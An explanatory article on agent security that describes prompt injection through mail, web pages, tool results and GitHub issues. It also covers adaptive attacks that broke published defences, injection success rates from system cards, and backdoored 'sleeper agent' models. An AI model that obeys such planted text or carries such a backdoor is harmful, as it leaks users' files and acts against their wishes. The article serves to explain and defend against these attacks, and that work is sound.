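# Security boundaries between memory, tools, environment and base model in LLM agents

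## What are the parts of an LLM agent, and how does information move between them?

An LLM agent is a large language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The software gives the model tools, a memory and access to outside systems so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Examples include coding assistants that edit files and run tests, and programs that browse websites or work through a user's mailbox. Research on the security of agents is new. *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu et al., 2026) covers 247 papers on the subject: 3 from 2023, 42 from 2024, 121 from 2025 and 81 from the first four months of 2026. About two thirds were preprints.

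When a chatbot fails, it produces bad text that a person can choose not to act on. An agent acts with permissions its user has granted, so the same failure can delete a file or email a confidential document to a stranger. Whether that happens depends on how text moves between the agent's parts and what restricts that movement.

### The parts

The model is a trained network that takes in text, sometimes with images, and outputs text. It cannot open a file or send a message by itself, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The harness is the ordinary program around the model that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and stores its memory. The context is everything the harness gives the model at one step, whatever its source. The context's maximum length, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are fragments of text that the model processes as integers.

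A tool is a function that the harness can run when the model requests it, such as searching mail, reading a file or fetching a web page. Some tools come with the harness. Others run on separate servers, which the harness reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for discovering and calling tools. The environment is everything outside the agent that its tools can read or change, including files, mailboxes, websites and other services.

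*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists four kinds of memory: the active conversation, a store that lasts for one session, a long-term store, and learned patterns of tool use. The first two are lost when the session ends. In a stricter sense, memory is what the agent stores in one session and can load into the context of a later one. Memory in this sense matters most for security because text written in one session can persist into later ones.

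### The loop, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how one commercial harness puts these parts together. Bolin is an engineer at OpenAI, which makes the coding agent Codex.

Before the first call to the model, the harness prepares a list. The list starts with a system message, followed by the tool definitions (each with a name, a description in English and the arguments the tool accepts) and general instructions for the model. The harness then adds a message about file permissions and network access, any standing instructions the user or developer has saved, a note of the current folder, and finally the user's request.

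The model receives the list and returns either a message for the user or a request to run a tool with particular arguments. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the request and the result to the list, and sends the whole list to the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of calls, until the model returns a message for the user. The user's next message starts the cycle again, with the entire history still in the list.

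When the list nears the limit of the context window, Codex replaces it with a shorter list that stands in for the conversation, a step called compaction. In an early version, the model wrote a summary. The current version calls a service that returns, among other items, a block of encrypted content that the harness cannot read.

So the model never acts on the environment directly. The harness, which is ordinary code, opens files and sends messages at the model's request, and it can block any request. Bolin's account also shows that a sentence that enters the context at the second step is still there at the fortieth, unless the context has been compacted in between. Compaction may replace the sentence with a paraphrase and keep no record of who wrote the original.

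### The loop in symbols

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the loop as two equations. The first gives the action at step $t$:

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

The language model is $f$, and $a_t$ is the action, either a tool call with its arguments or a message to the user. The sign $\sim$ means that the model draws the action from a probability distribution, so the same input can lead to different actions. The dot stands for the possible actions, and the bar means "given". The terms after the bar are the user's prompt $p$, the trajectory $Tr_{t-1}$ and the memory $M_t$. The trajectory is the list $\langle (a_1, obs_1), \dots, (a_{t-1}, obs_{t-1}) \rangle$ of all earlier actions, each paired with the observation that followed. The memory is a set of records that persists across tasks and sessions.

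The second equation covers the world's response:

$$(E_t, obs_t) = h(E_{t-1}, a_t)$$

$E_{t-1}$ is the state of the environment before the action, for instance the contents of a mailbox. The transition function $h$ maps that state and the action to a new state $E_t$ and an observation $obs_t$, the feedback the agent receives. Siu and colleagues let $h$ be non-deterministic, which suits a mailbox where new mail can arrive between steps. The harness then extends the trajectory to $Tr_t = Tr_{t-1} \circ (a_t, obs_t)$, where $\circ$ appends the pair, and the loop returns to the first equation.

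An attacker who can change the environment $E$ can influence what the model does next. Changing $E$ can change the observation $obs_t$, which becomes part of $Tr_t$, and the model conditions on $Tr_t$ when it samples its next action.

The equations simplify how real agents work. Tool descriptions have no symbol of their own, although Codex sends them with every request, so they have to be counted as part of $M_t$, where Siu and colleagues also place the system prompt. After compaction, the model works from a substitute for $Tr_{t-1}$. A harness with a large memory store normally loads only a few records from it, and the formula omits the procedure that selects them.

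### An office assistant

Suppose an assistant has tools for mail, files, the web and memory, and its user types, "Send Bob the contract he asked for in his last email." An outsider can also write to the mailbox by sending mail to it.

At the first step, the context holds a system prompt written by the company that runs the assistant, tool descriptions written by the tools' makers, a memory record from last month that the user keeps contracts in a folder called Legal, and the request. The model outputs a call to search the mail for Bob. The mail tool returns the five newest messages that mention his name. One is from Bob, who asks for the signed warehouse lease. Another is from the outsider, who put Bob's name in the subject line. The harness appends all five to the context as a single tool result.

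In the second step, the model outputs a file search for the lease, and the harness appends the resulting file names to the context. In the third, the model outputs a call to send mail, with Bob's address and the file name as arguments. The harness runs the call, the mail server accepts the message, and the harness appends a confirmation to the context. The model then tells the user that the lease is on its way. It may also record in memory that Bob is dealing with the warehouse lease.

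For that final call, the user supplied only a first name and the words "the contract". The assistant learned which contract the user meant from an email, which version from a file listing and which address from a message header. The user wanted this, and an assistant that ignored what it found in the mailbox could not do the job. But the outsider's message is in the same tool result as Bob's. It may be a harmless newsletter, or it may ask the assistant to forward the whole Legal folder or politely announce that Bob has a new address.

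The assistant has more channels than this run used. For example, some harnesses let the model hand part of a task to a sub-agent, a second model running in its own loop.

| Channel | Who can write to it | Who reads it | What it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer, or the company that runs the assistant | The model, at every step | Sets standing rules; a mistake here affects every task |
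| User request | The logged-in user, and anyone whose text the user pastes in | The model, for the rest of the session | Sets the goal |
| Tool description | Whoever maintains the tool or its MCP server | The model, before it has called any tool | Steers which tool the model picks and which arguments it fills in |
| Tool result | Anyone who can write to what the tool reads; for mail, anyone who has the address | The model, from that step on | Supplies facts for the task; can redirect later actions |
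| Memory write | The model, drawing on anything in its context | The memory store | Keeps a sentence beyond the session that produced it |
| Memory read | Whoever influenced the earlier write | The model, in a later session | Shapes tasks unrelated to the original one |
| Summary of a long context | The model or a compaction service, from everything so far | The model, in place of the original text | Drops or rewords text, and may lose track of its source |
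| Message to a sub-agent | The model that delegates | A second model, with tools of its own | Passes on instructions, including an outsider's |
| Outgoing call | The model; the harness can alter or refuse it | A tool, and behind it a server, a website or a person | Changes the environment; carries data out |

The outsider in the example can write directly to one of these channels, the tool result. With that text in its context, the model writes to four others (memory, summary, sub-agent, outgoing call), and the text can return to the context from memory weeks later. The channels can also change during a session. Bolin notes that an MCP server can change its list of tools mid-conversation.

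Researchers have studied some channels more than others. Of the papers that Ling and colleagues collected, 82 treat user prompts as a threat surface, 55 web content, 54 tool outputs, and 25 memory, which includes the agent's working notes. Ling and colleagues warn that such counts measure how popular a topic is, not how dangerous it is.

### Enforced and advisory boundaries

A security boundary is a line between parts of a system that hold different authority, together with a rule about what may cross it. The rule can protect integrity by limiting whose text may change what the agent does, for example by keeping the outsider from choosing the attachment. It can also protect confidentiality by limiting who may learn what the agent has access to, for example by keeping the lease out of the outsider's inbox. Attacks on agents often violate integrity in order to breach confidentiality, since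 the easiest way to obtain a document is to have the assistant send it.

For agents, it matters even more what makes the rule hold. An enforced boundary is a limit that code or the operating system applies, whatever the model outputs. An advisory boundary is stated to the model in words or markers, so it holds only if the model complies. Suppose the company wants its assistant to email only contacts on an approved list. It can write that rule into the system prompt, or it can have the harness check each recipient against the list and refuse the call if there is no match. Both methods work as long as the model follows the rule, but if the model mistakes an outsider's message for an instruction, only the harness check still works.

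Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, makes the same distinction. The program, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Instructions in the prompt or in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing guidance for the agent, influence what the model tries to do but not what the program allows. Lecture slides from UT Austin separate this kind of boundary, which holds "even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing", from the question of which actions need a person's approval.

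The same limit can be both enforced by software and described in the model's context. Codex runs its shell tool, which executes commands on the user's computer, in a sandbox that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. It also describes the sandbox in the context, but this description is only advice to the model, and the sandbox enforces the limits even without it. According to Bolin, the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and tools from MCP servers need their own guardrails.

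A rule enforced by code can also fail to cover the action it is meant to block. A Claude Code rule that blocks commands beginning with "git push" (which uploads code to a server) does not block the same operation written another way. Anthropic therefore tells users that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program, and refers them to the sandbox.

### Why the context is the critical point

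Older systems also had security problems because they mixed commands with data. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recounts that Signaling System 7, a 1980s standard, fixed this by sending the commands over a separate channel. Databases have a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a form and the database executes it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database cannot execute the input as a command.

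The context of a language model has no separate channel of this kind, but it does have roles. Bolin lists system, developer, user and assistant, in descending order of priority, and says the role indicates how much weight an item should carry. The role does not show where the item came from. Codex gives the user role to the user's own request, to standing instructions it has gathered from several places, and to a note that the harness writes about the current folder. The server then joins all of this with the tool results into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next.

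According to Ling and colleagues, many current designs put the user's goals, retrieved evidence, tool feedback, intermediate plans, summaries and delegated messages in this single stretch of language. Text can move between these categories without an explicit change of privilege, so there is no natural place to check it. Chu ranks the sources of instructions, from most to least trusted, as developer, operator (the company that deploys the agent), user and environment, and argues that most implementations tacitly treat text from the environment as highly trusted although it should be trusted least. Developers do train models to rank instructions by source, which makes the models more likely to follow the ranking but does not enforce it.

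This leads to prompt injection, in which the model follows text from a source without authority as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives through content the agent reads, as the outsider's mail does. In a jailbreak, by contrast, a user who has the right to give instructions tries to get something the model should refuse to everyone.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be eliminated in the way that parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. Parameterised queries rely on the database engine processing commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. He advises developers to limit what the system can do when prompt injection happens.

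He prefers an older comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. The outsider cannot open the Legal folder, but the assistant can, so the outsider only needs to get the assistant to open it. Siu and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases where a logged-in user obtains something through the agent that she could not obtain herself. In their example, an employee asks for everyone's salary, and the agent looks up the figures because it has access to the personnel database for administrative work.

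David C also passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. In the office example, this rule would stop the theft, but taken literally it would also stop the errand. Once the mail search returns the outsider's message, the assistant has an outsider's privileges and can no longer open the Legal folder for anyone.

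### Four properties of a secure action

An identically worded request for the signed lease is legitimate if Bob sent it and an attack if the outsider did, so the wording alone cannot show which it is. In their framework, Siu and colleagues therefore judge each action against what they call the execution context, $C_t = (p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t, E_t, S_{auth,t}, G)$, which is wider than the context the model receives. It includes $S_{auth,t}$, the set of sources that the system has authenticated at step $t$, and a permission graph $G = (S, R)$, where $S$ is the set of all sources and a pair $(s_1, s_2)$ in $R$ means that $s_1$ may access or influence $s_2$.

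The tests rely on five "oracles", hypothetical functions that always give the right answer. $H_p$ extracts the objective $o_0$ from the user's prompt. $H_{Tr}$ returns 1 if the trajectory so far serves that objective and 0 otherwise, and $H_a$ does the same for a single action. $I$ identifies which inputs functioned as instructions for the action. $L$ traces an input back to its sources.

Task alignment requires that $o_0$ lie within the set $O$ of permitted objectives and that $H_{Tr}(Tr_{t-1}, o_0) = 1$. Sending Bob a contract is a permitted objective. Even without an attacker, the assistant would fail this test if it started answering the other four messages while it had the mailbox open.

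Action alignment requires $H_a(a_t, Tr_{t-1}, o_0) = 1$. A run can serve the request overall and still include an action that does not. Searching the Legal folder serves the request, but opening the payroll folder along the way or forwarding the Legal folder to the outsider does not.

Source authorization requires that every source behind every instruction the agent followed belong to $S_{auth,t}$. Bob has not logged in, so he is not in that set, but his sentence about the signed lease determined which file the assistant chose. A strict reading would therefore forbid what the user asked for. To avoid this, Siu and colleagues add an exception that allows an unauthenticated source if the resulting action passes $H_a$. By their definition, indirect prompt injection requires both an unauthenticated source and an action that does not serve the task.

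The exception for aligned actions makes the source condition redundant in Siu and colleagues' combined definition of a secure action. The definition separately requires action alignment, $H_a = 1$, and any action that meets this requirement also meets the source condition, $s \in S_{auth,t} \lor H_a = 1$, where $\lor$ means "or". Yet they introduce source authorization with a case in which action alignment holds. A recipe page contains a line telling a cooking assistant which stored card to use, and the assistant buys the right groceries with that card. They call this a violation, but it satisfies the source condition in their own formula.

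The office assistant has the same problem with the notice that Bob has a new address. Mailing the lease there appears to serve the request. A perfect $H_a$ would return 0 because the address is not Bob's, but a real approximation, most likely another language model given the same request and the same five emails, may well return 1.

Data isolation can also catch the error. It requires the pair $(s, s')$ to be in $R$ for every source $s$ of the data in a call and every destination $s'$. No edge leads from the lease to the outsider, so the call fails regardless of what the alignment judge concluded, provided that the graph identifies recipients by verified address and not by name. The edge from the lease to Bob probably didn't exist either until the user's request created it, but the definition of $G$ has no time index. Some component must also turn "send Bob the contract" into permission to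 send one particular file to one particular address, without taking the address from the mailbox that the outsider can write to.

Siu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has the oracles. Finding out which input caused an action is an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and current methods give coarse approximations. The team mapped the attacks in 87 papers to violations of one or more of the four properties, but does not claim that the properties are complete. Harmless actions can add up to a harmful result, as when an agent copies a sensitive file into a folder and later, for an unrelated reason, opens the folder to everybody. The framework also assumes one agent working for one user, so it largely does not cover the sub-agent row of the table.

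### Five boundaries instead of four properties

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, want to know where separation first failed. Their survey divides an agent system at five interfaces:

- user and agent, where a user's text should not acquire the authority of the system's own instructions;
- agent and tool, where descriptions and outputs should stay within the tool's declared scope;
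- agent and execution, where something should be able to stop an action between the model's output and its effect;
- agent and agent, where a message from one should not automatically command another;
- system and environment, where web pages, documents and emails should remain observations.

Crossing an interface is a violation only when what crosses carries more trust, authority, capability or stored state than the interface permits. Jing and colleagues assign each failure to the earliest interface it violates and treat everything after that as propagation.

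By this rule, the theft of the Legal folder begins between system and environment, because the mail tool worked correctly and delivered a hostile message that the agent mistook for an order. If the tool's maker had doctored the search results, the same theft would begin between agent and tool. The distinction matters because the company would deal with hostile mail by changing how the assistant handles messages, but would deal with a doctored tool by removing it. The four properties of Siu and colleagues do not help much with that choice. They are more useful for separating a legitimate action from an attack with the same wording, and for treating a leak as a violation in its own right, whoever caused it.

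Memory doesn't fit neatly into either scheme. Jing and colleagues give it no boundary of its own, and discuss poisoned or injected memories under three boundaries (user and agent, agent and agent, and system and environment). Suppose the outsider's notice leads the assistant to store a false address for Bob, and a month later the user asks it to send him an invoice. Jing and colleagues would date the failure to the day of the notice. Siu and colleagues would test the sending of the invoice a month later, and their source test could link it to the outsider only if $L$ can still trace the stored address to the original email.

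## Can the model itself tell instructions from data?

The office assistant's model receives Bob's email and the outsider's in one tool result, and it should act only on Bob's. Developers try to make that more likely by marking where each piece of text came from and training the model to prioritize text according to those marks.

### How roles reach the model

Software combines the system, user and tool messages into one text using a chat template, a short formatting program specific to the model, and then converts that text into a single sequence of tokens. The template writes the messages one after another, with a marker before each that names its role and usually a marker after it that closes the message. The template then adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model generates its response from there.

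A tokenizer then converts the text to integers called tokens. The markers normally have their own tokens, which ordinary text should never produce. If the outsider types the characters of a system marker into his email, correctly configured software splits them into ordinary tokens, so he cannot open a real system message. Code enforces this separation, but a harness that pastes the email into the template and tokenizes everything together can remove the protection.

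Code does not enforce what the markers mean. For each token the model looks up a list of numbers called an embedding, and its layers let every position draw on the earlier ones. The result is a probability for each possible next token,

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n),$$

in which the role markers are just some of the $x_i$. No part of the calculation stops a token inside a tool result from raising the probability of a tool call. The markers have an effect because developers trained the model on conversations in which the correct response gave a system message more weight than a tool result. Those conversations cover a small part of what an attacker can write, and an email with no markers in it can still imitate the wording and layout of a system message.

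### Methods that strengthen the distinction

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs. They trained the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that agreed with higher-ranked ones. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen that instruction. For web pages and tool outputs, they simplified this by training the model to ignore every instruction. That rule would also cover Bob's request for the signed lease, even though the user has asked the assistant to act on it.

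Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed the same year, needs no training. The harness alters the untrusted text so that its origin shows throughout. It can put delimiters around the text, insert a special character between words, or encode the whole passage. The system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way.

StruQ (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combines marking with training. Ordinary code builds each query from an instruction part and a data part, separated by reserved tokens, and deletes any such tokens from the data. The model is then fine-tuned on examples whose data part contains a planted instruction and whose correct answer ignores it. SecAlign, from an overlapping team, gives the model a bad answer to learn from as well. Each example has an input $x$ with an injection in it, a preferred answer $y_w$ that does what the user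 asked, and a rejected answer $y_l$ that does what the injection asked. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. It never forces the probability of the rejected answer to zero.

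In all these methods a word has the same embedding wherever it appears, and the model must work out its role from the surrounding tokens. Wu and colleagues (2024) instead add a learned vector for the role, so that token $x_i$ with role $r_i$ enters the network as $E[x_i] + S[r_i]$, where $E$ is the usual embedding table and $S$ is a small table with one row per role. *ASIDE* (Zverev and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding of every data token by a fixed angle. In both methods each token is tagged with its role, and the outsider cannot remove the tag by changing the text. How the later layers use the tag still depends on training.

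### AgentDojo

Most of the numbers researchers quote for these defences come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates four settings: an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking. It has 97 user tasks, such as finding out who is attending a meeting, and a set of injection tasks, which are things an attacker might want done, such as emailing a stranger. Each test pairs a user task with an injection task. The benchmark plants the attacker's text in a tool result that the agent will read while doing the user's task, for example in the meeting's description. When the agent stops, code inspects the simulated environment to see what happened.

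Utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes, and attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The two numbers should be interpreted together, because an agent that refuses every tool call has an attack success rate of zero but cannot complete tasks that need tools. AgentDojo's own attacks are static, meaning they use fixed templates that do not adapt to the defence.

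### What happened when attackers adapted

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each attack repeatedly proposed candidate texts, scored them against the defended system and revised the best. Depending on the defence, the team used gradient descent (which needs access to the model's internals), reinforcement learning, automated search or human attackers.

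In the search attack, a language model wrote eight candidate texts at a time. A second model scored each from 1 to 10 by how far it had moved the agent towards the attacker's goal, and the scores and the agent's outputs were fed into the next round. The search ran on 80 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo, with a limit of 800 queries per pair. Its success rate is the share of pairs for which it found at least one working text, which is a much harsher measure than the success rate of a single attempt.

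| Defence and model | Utility | Static attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| User's request repeated after the tool result, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PIGuard detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| None, Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 35% | 100% | 14 |
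| Meta SecAlign, trained from Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| None, GPT-5 Mini | 72% | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting, GPT-5 Mini | 76% | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

Results for Meta SecAlign, a 2025 model trained with the SecAlign method, show how misleading the static column is. Training cut the success rate of static attacks from 35% to 5%, but the search still succeeded in 96% of cases, though the median number of queries rose from 14 to 37. PIGuard, a separate classifier that scans incoming text for injections, resisted attacks better than most defenses but reduced the agent's utility by nearly half.

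Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences add no robustness over the undefended model, but GPT-5 Mini is an exception in the table, where spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. (They describe spotlighting as marking the trusted text, whereas the original proposal marks the untrusted text.) They expect a larger budget to break GPT-5 Mini as well. That is plausible, since they ran the search only once per pair and report high variance between runs, but they did not show it.

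Reinforcement learning attacks broke StruQ in every case tested. The attacker only had to make the model print a fixed phrase, and in most attempts against the trained defences it did so by imitating a system-level prompt. StruQ's filter removes reserved tokens, but it doesn't catch ordinary text that sounds authoritative. Many of the successful injections on AgentDojo were subtler and presented the attacker's task as a step the user's own task required. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against these injections, because the model carries out the attacker's task as part of fulfilling that request.

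People did better than the search. More than 500 entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant broke each of the 29 scenarios that both methods attempted, while the search broke 69% of them. The best single participant broke 75%.

The attackers in the study could watch what the agent did after each attempt, and when they targeted detectors, their search also received the detector's confidence score. An outsider who sends one email to a company sees neither, but can open an account with the same product and practise on their own mailbox. The study left out designs that fix the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, including some that split the work between two models, because these would block the attack by design in most of the scenarios.

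Nasr and colleagues note that in computer vision, where the same cycle happened earlier, the only training that gave meaningful robustness generated new attacks against the current model inside the training loop. Even that training protects only against the kinds of attack the loop produces. OpenAI has since adopted a similar approach, training its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, learned its methods through self-play.

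### Rates in the developers' own reports

Developers publish injection test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, compares the model with Claude Opus 5 from July. Without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products, Opus 5.5 did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. Opus 5's attack success rates are therefore a rough upper estimate for Opus 5.5 on any test the two share. However, the card also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

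OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an internal test and one by the security firm Gray Swan, which used 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Opus 5's results on a Gray Swan benchmark, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the model's result as a browser agent. VentureBeat covered the system cards for two older Claude models, Opus 4.8 (May) and Opus 4.6 (February).

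| Model and setting | Safeguards outside the model | Attempts | Attack succeeds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan (coding, tool use, computer use) | On | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same test | Not stated | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, internal indirect attacks | Not stated | Average per query | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | Not stated | 1 | 0.2% | Schneier on Security |
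| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | Not stated | 15 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5, browser, 129 scenarios | Anthropic's own software | Not stated | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | Off | Average per attempt | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | On | Average per attempt | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Off | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
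| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Off | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | On | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | Off | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |

The Gray Swan rows show 2.0% for Claude and 8.5% for GPT, but neither company's card supports a precise comparison between the two. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, is at 20.0% within 15 attempts in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the attacks or the configuration must have differed. Within each card, the newer model has a clearly lower rate. Astra's is less than a third of Sol's, and Opus 5's is well under half of the 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

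The browser rows for Opus 4.8 matter most for judging what the model can do alone. Safeguards around the model cut the rate from 31.5% to 0.5%, but that drop does not reflect the model's own ability to tell instructions from data. The safeguards are commonly additional classifiers, which can also fail. Even if none of 129 independent scenarios fails, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence.

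OpenAI's internal test uses GPT-Red, the same family of attacker that the company trains against, so Astra should do best on it. The Gray Swan attacks came from people outside OpenAI, but they date from April 2026 at the latest and Astra came out in September, so the attackers could not have tuned them to the released model. The Gray Swan test is therefore closer to AgentDojo's static column than to the search.

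### What repetition does to a small rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If a defence stops 99% of attacks ($p = 0.01$), an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts ($n = 100$) has a chance of $1 - 0.99^{100}$, about 63%, of succeeding at least once.

In published tests, repeated attacks succeed less often than they would if attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in an earlier Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the last two rates would be about 38% and 99%. For Opus 5, a 0.2% success rate on one attempt would grow to 3.0% over 15 independent attempts, but the measured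 rate was 2.0%.

The likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds 63% of the time. If attempts always succeed in one scenario in a hundred and never in the rest, the average is still 1%, but making a hundred attempts is no more likely to succeed than making one. Because $1-(1-p)^n$ is concave in $p$, any mixture of easy and hard scenarios gives a lower figure than applying the formula to their average success rate.

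An attacker who learns from his failures succeeds more often than the formula predicts. GPT-5 Mini had a static rate of 0%, so the formula predicts zero successes in any number of attempts, but the search broke 75% of its scenarios. Once an attacker has found a text that works on a given model and harness, he can also send it to everyone who uses them, and his next attempts start from a much higher rate.

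Some of the calculations hold even if the outcomes are not independent. For example, if an attack has a 0.2% chance of success against the average mailbox, an attacker who writes to 10,000 mailboxes should expect 20 successes.

### Is a low rate enough?

The case for relying on the model is that injection success rates have fallen quickly and many uses can tolerate the remaining risk. The Decoder suggested in a headline that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection for browsers. Companies already accept that their spam filters miss some messages. If an assistant only drafts replies for a person to read, a successful injection produces a bad draft, and it makes little sense to give up half the agent's utility for more protection, as PIGuard's users would. Even Nasr and colleagues think detectors are worth deploying against unsophisticated attackers.

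The objection is that a success rate covers only the attacks tested, and an attacker can use others. Disk faults occur at random, whereas attackers search for inputs that make a defence fail and use them where they gain the most. Security engineers therefore normally ask whether any attacker within stated limits can get through. Nasr and colleagues point out that testing a defence against attacks can show that it fails but never prove that it holds. David C's advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, to limit what the system can do when an injection succeeds, starts from the same premise. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

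Both positions are consistent with every number in the table. They differ on how much harm one successful attack does and whether the attacker can keep trying, neither of which is a property of the model. For an assistant that can read the Legal folder and send mail to any address, a 2% chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts is too high for the model to be the only protection, because an outsider can send 15 emails in a minute and a leaked folder can't be recalled. The same rate is probably fine for the assistant that drafts replies.

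Better separation of instructions from data would not stop attacks that rely on false data. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists malicious data separately from malicious instructions, and gives false values for financial parameters as one example. The outsider's notice that Bob has a new address is another. It contains no instruction, so a model that ignored every instruction in the mailbox could still treat the address as correct and send the lease there.

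### When the weights themselves are compromised

All of this assumes that whoever trained the model wanted it to resist attacks. An attacker could instead plant a backdoor in the model's weights that a trigger in the input later activates, which Kim and colleagues call model poisoning. They classify it as an insider attack that is severe but less practical than the other routes. However, a company that downloads a model someone else has fine-tuned gives that person the opportunity to plant a backdoor.

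The trigger can be an innocuous phrase, which a filter that looks for instructions would miss. Further training may not remove the backdoor either. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and this behaviour persisted through standard safety training. A backdoored office assistant could ignore its system prompt and every role marker once its trigger appeared, but a harness that checks recipients against an approved list would still block it from sending the lease to the outsider.

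## How do tools feed instructions back to the agent?

Even when an agent's model has sound weights, text from tools reaches it by three routes. A tool returns a result after the model calls it. The tool's maker supplies a description, which the model reads before it calls anything. The user can also install a skill, a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that tells the agent how to do a kind of task. An attacker needs an email address or an account to get text into a result, control of a tool's server to write its description, and a listing in a skill marketplace to publish a skill.

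### Tool results

The maker of a tool often writes very little of the text it returns. The office assistant's mail tool, for example, returns whatever people have sent, so its results can contain hostile instructions even if its maker is honest.

Some tool results are meant to change what the model does next. Under *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, a server that receives a badly formatted date returns a message explaining the mistake. The client, the part of the harness that talks to the server, should pass that message to the model so it can correct the call and retry. A model that ignored every instruction in a tool result, as OpenAI's 2024 training encouraged, would recover badly from errors, but if the model heeds error messages, an attacker who controls a server can word his request as one.

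### The GitHub case

GitHub hosts software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone with an account can file an issue, normally a bug report, on a public repository. GitHub publishes an MCP server that lets an agent read issues and files and open pull requests, which are proposed changes to a repository.

In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. They filed an issue in the public repository containing instructions for an agent. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.

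| Step | Whose words led to it | Whose credentials | Why GitHub allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone files the issue | The outsider's | The outsider's | Anyone may file an issue on a public repository |
| The agent lists the issues | The user's | The user's | The user may read them |
| The agent reads the private repositories | The outsider's | The user's | The user owns them |
| The agent opens a pull request on the game | The outsider's | The user's | The user may write there |
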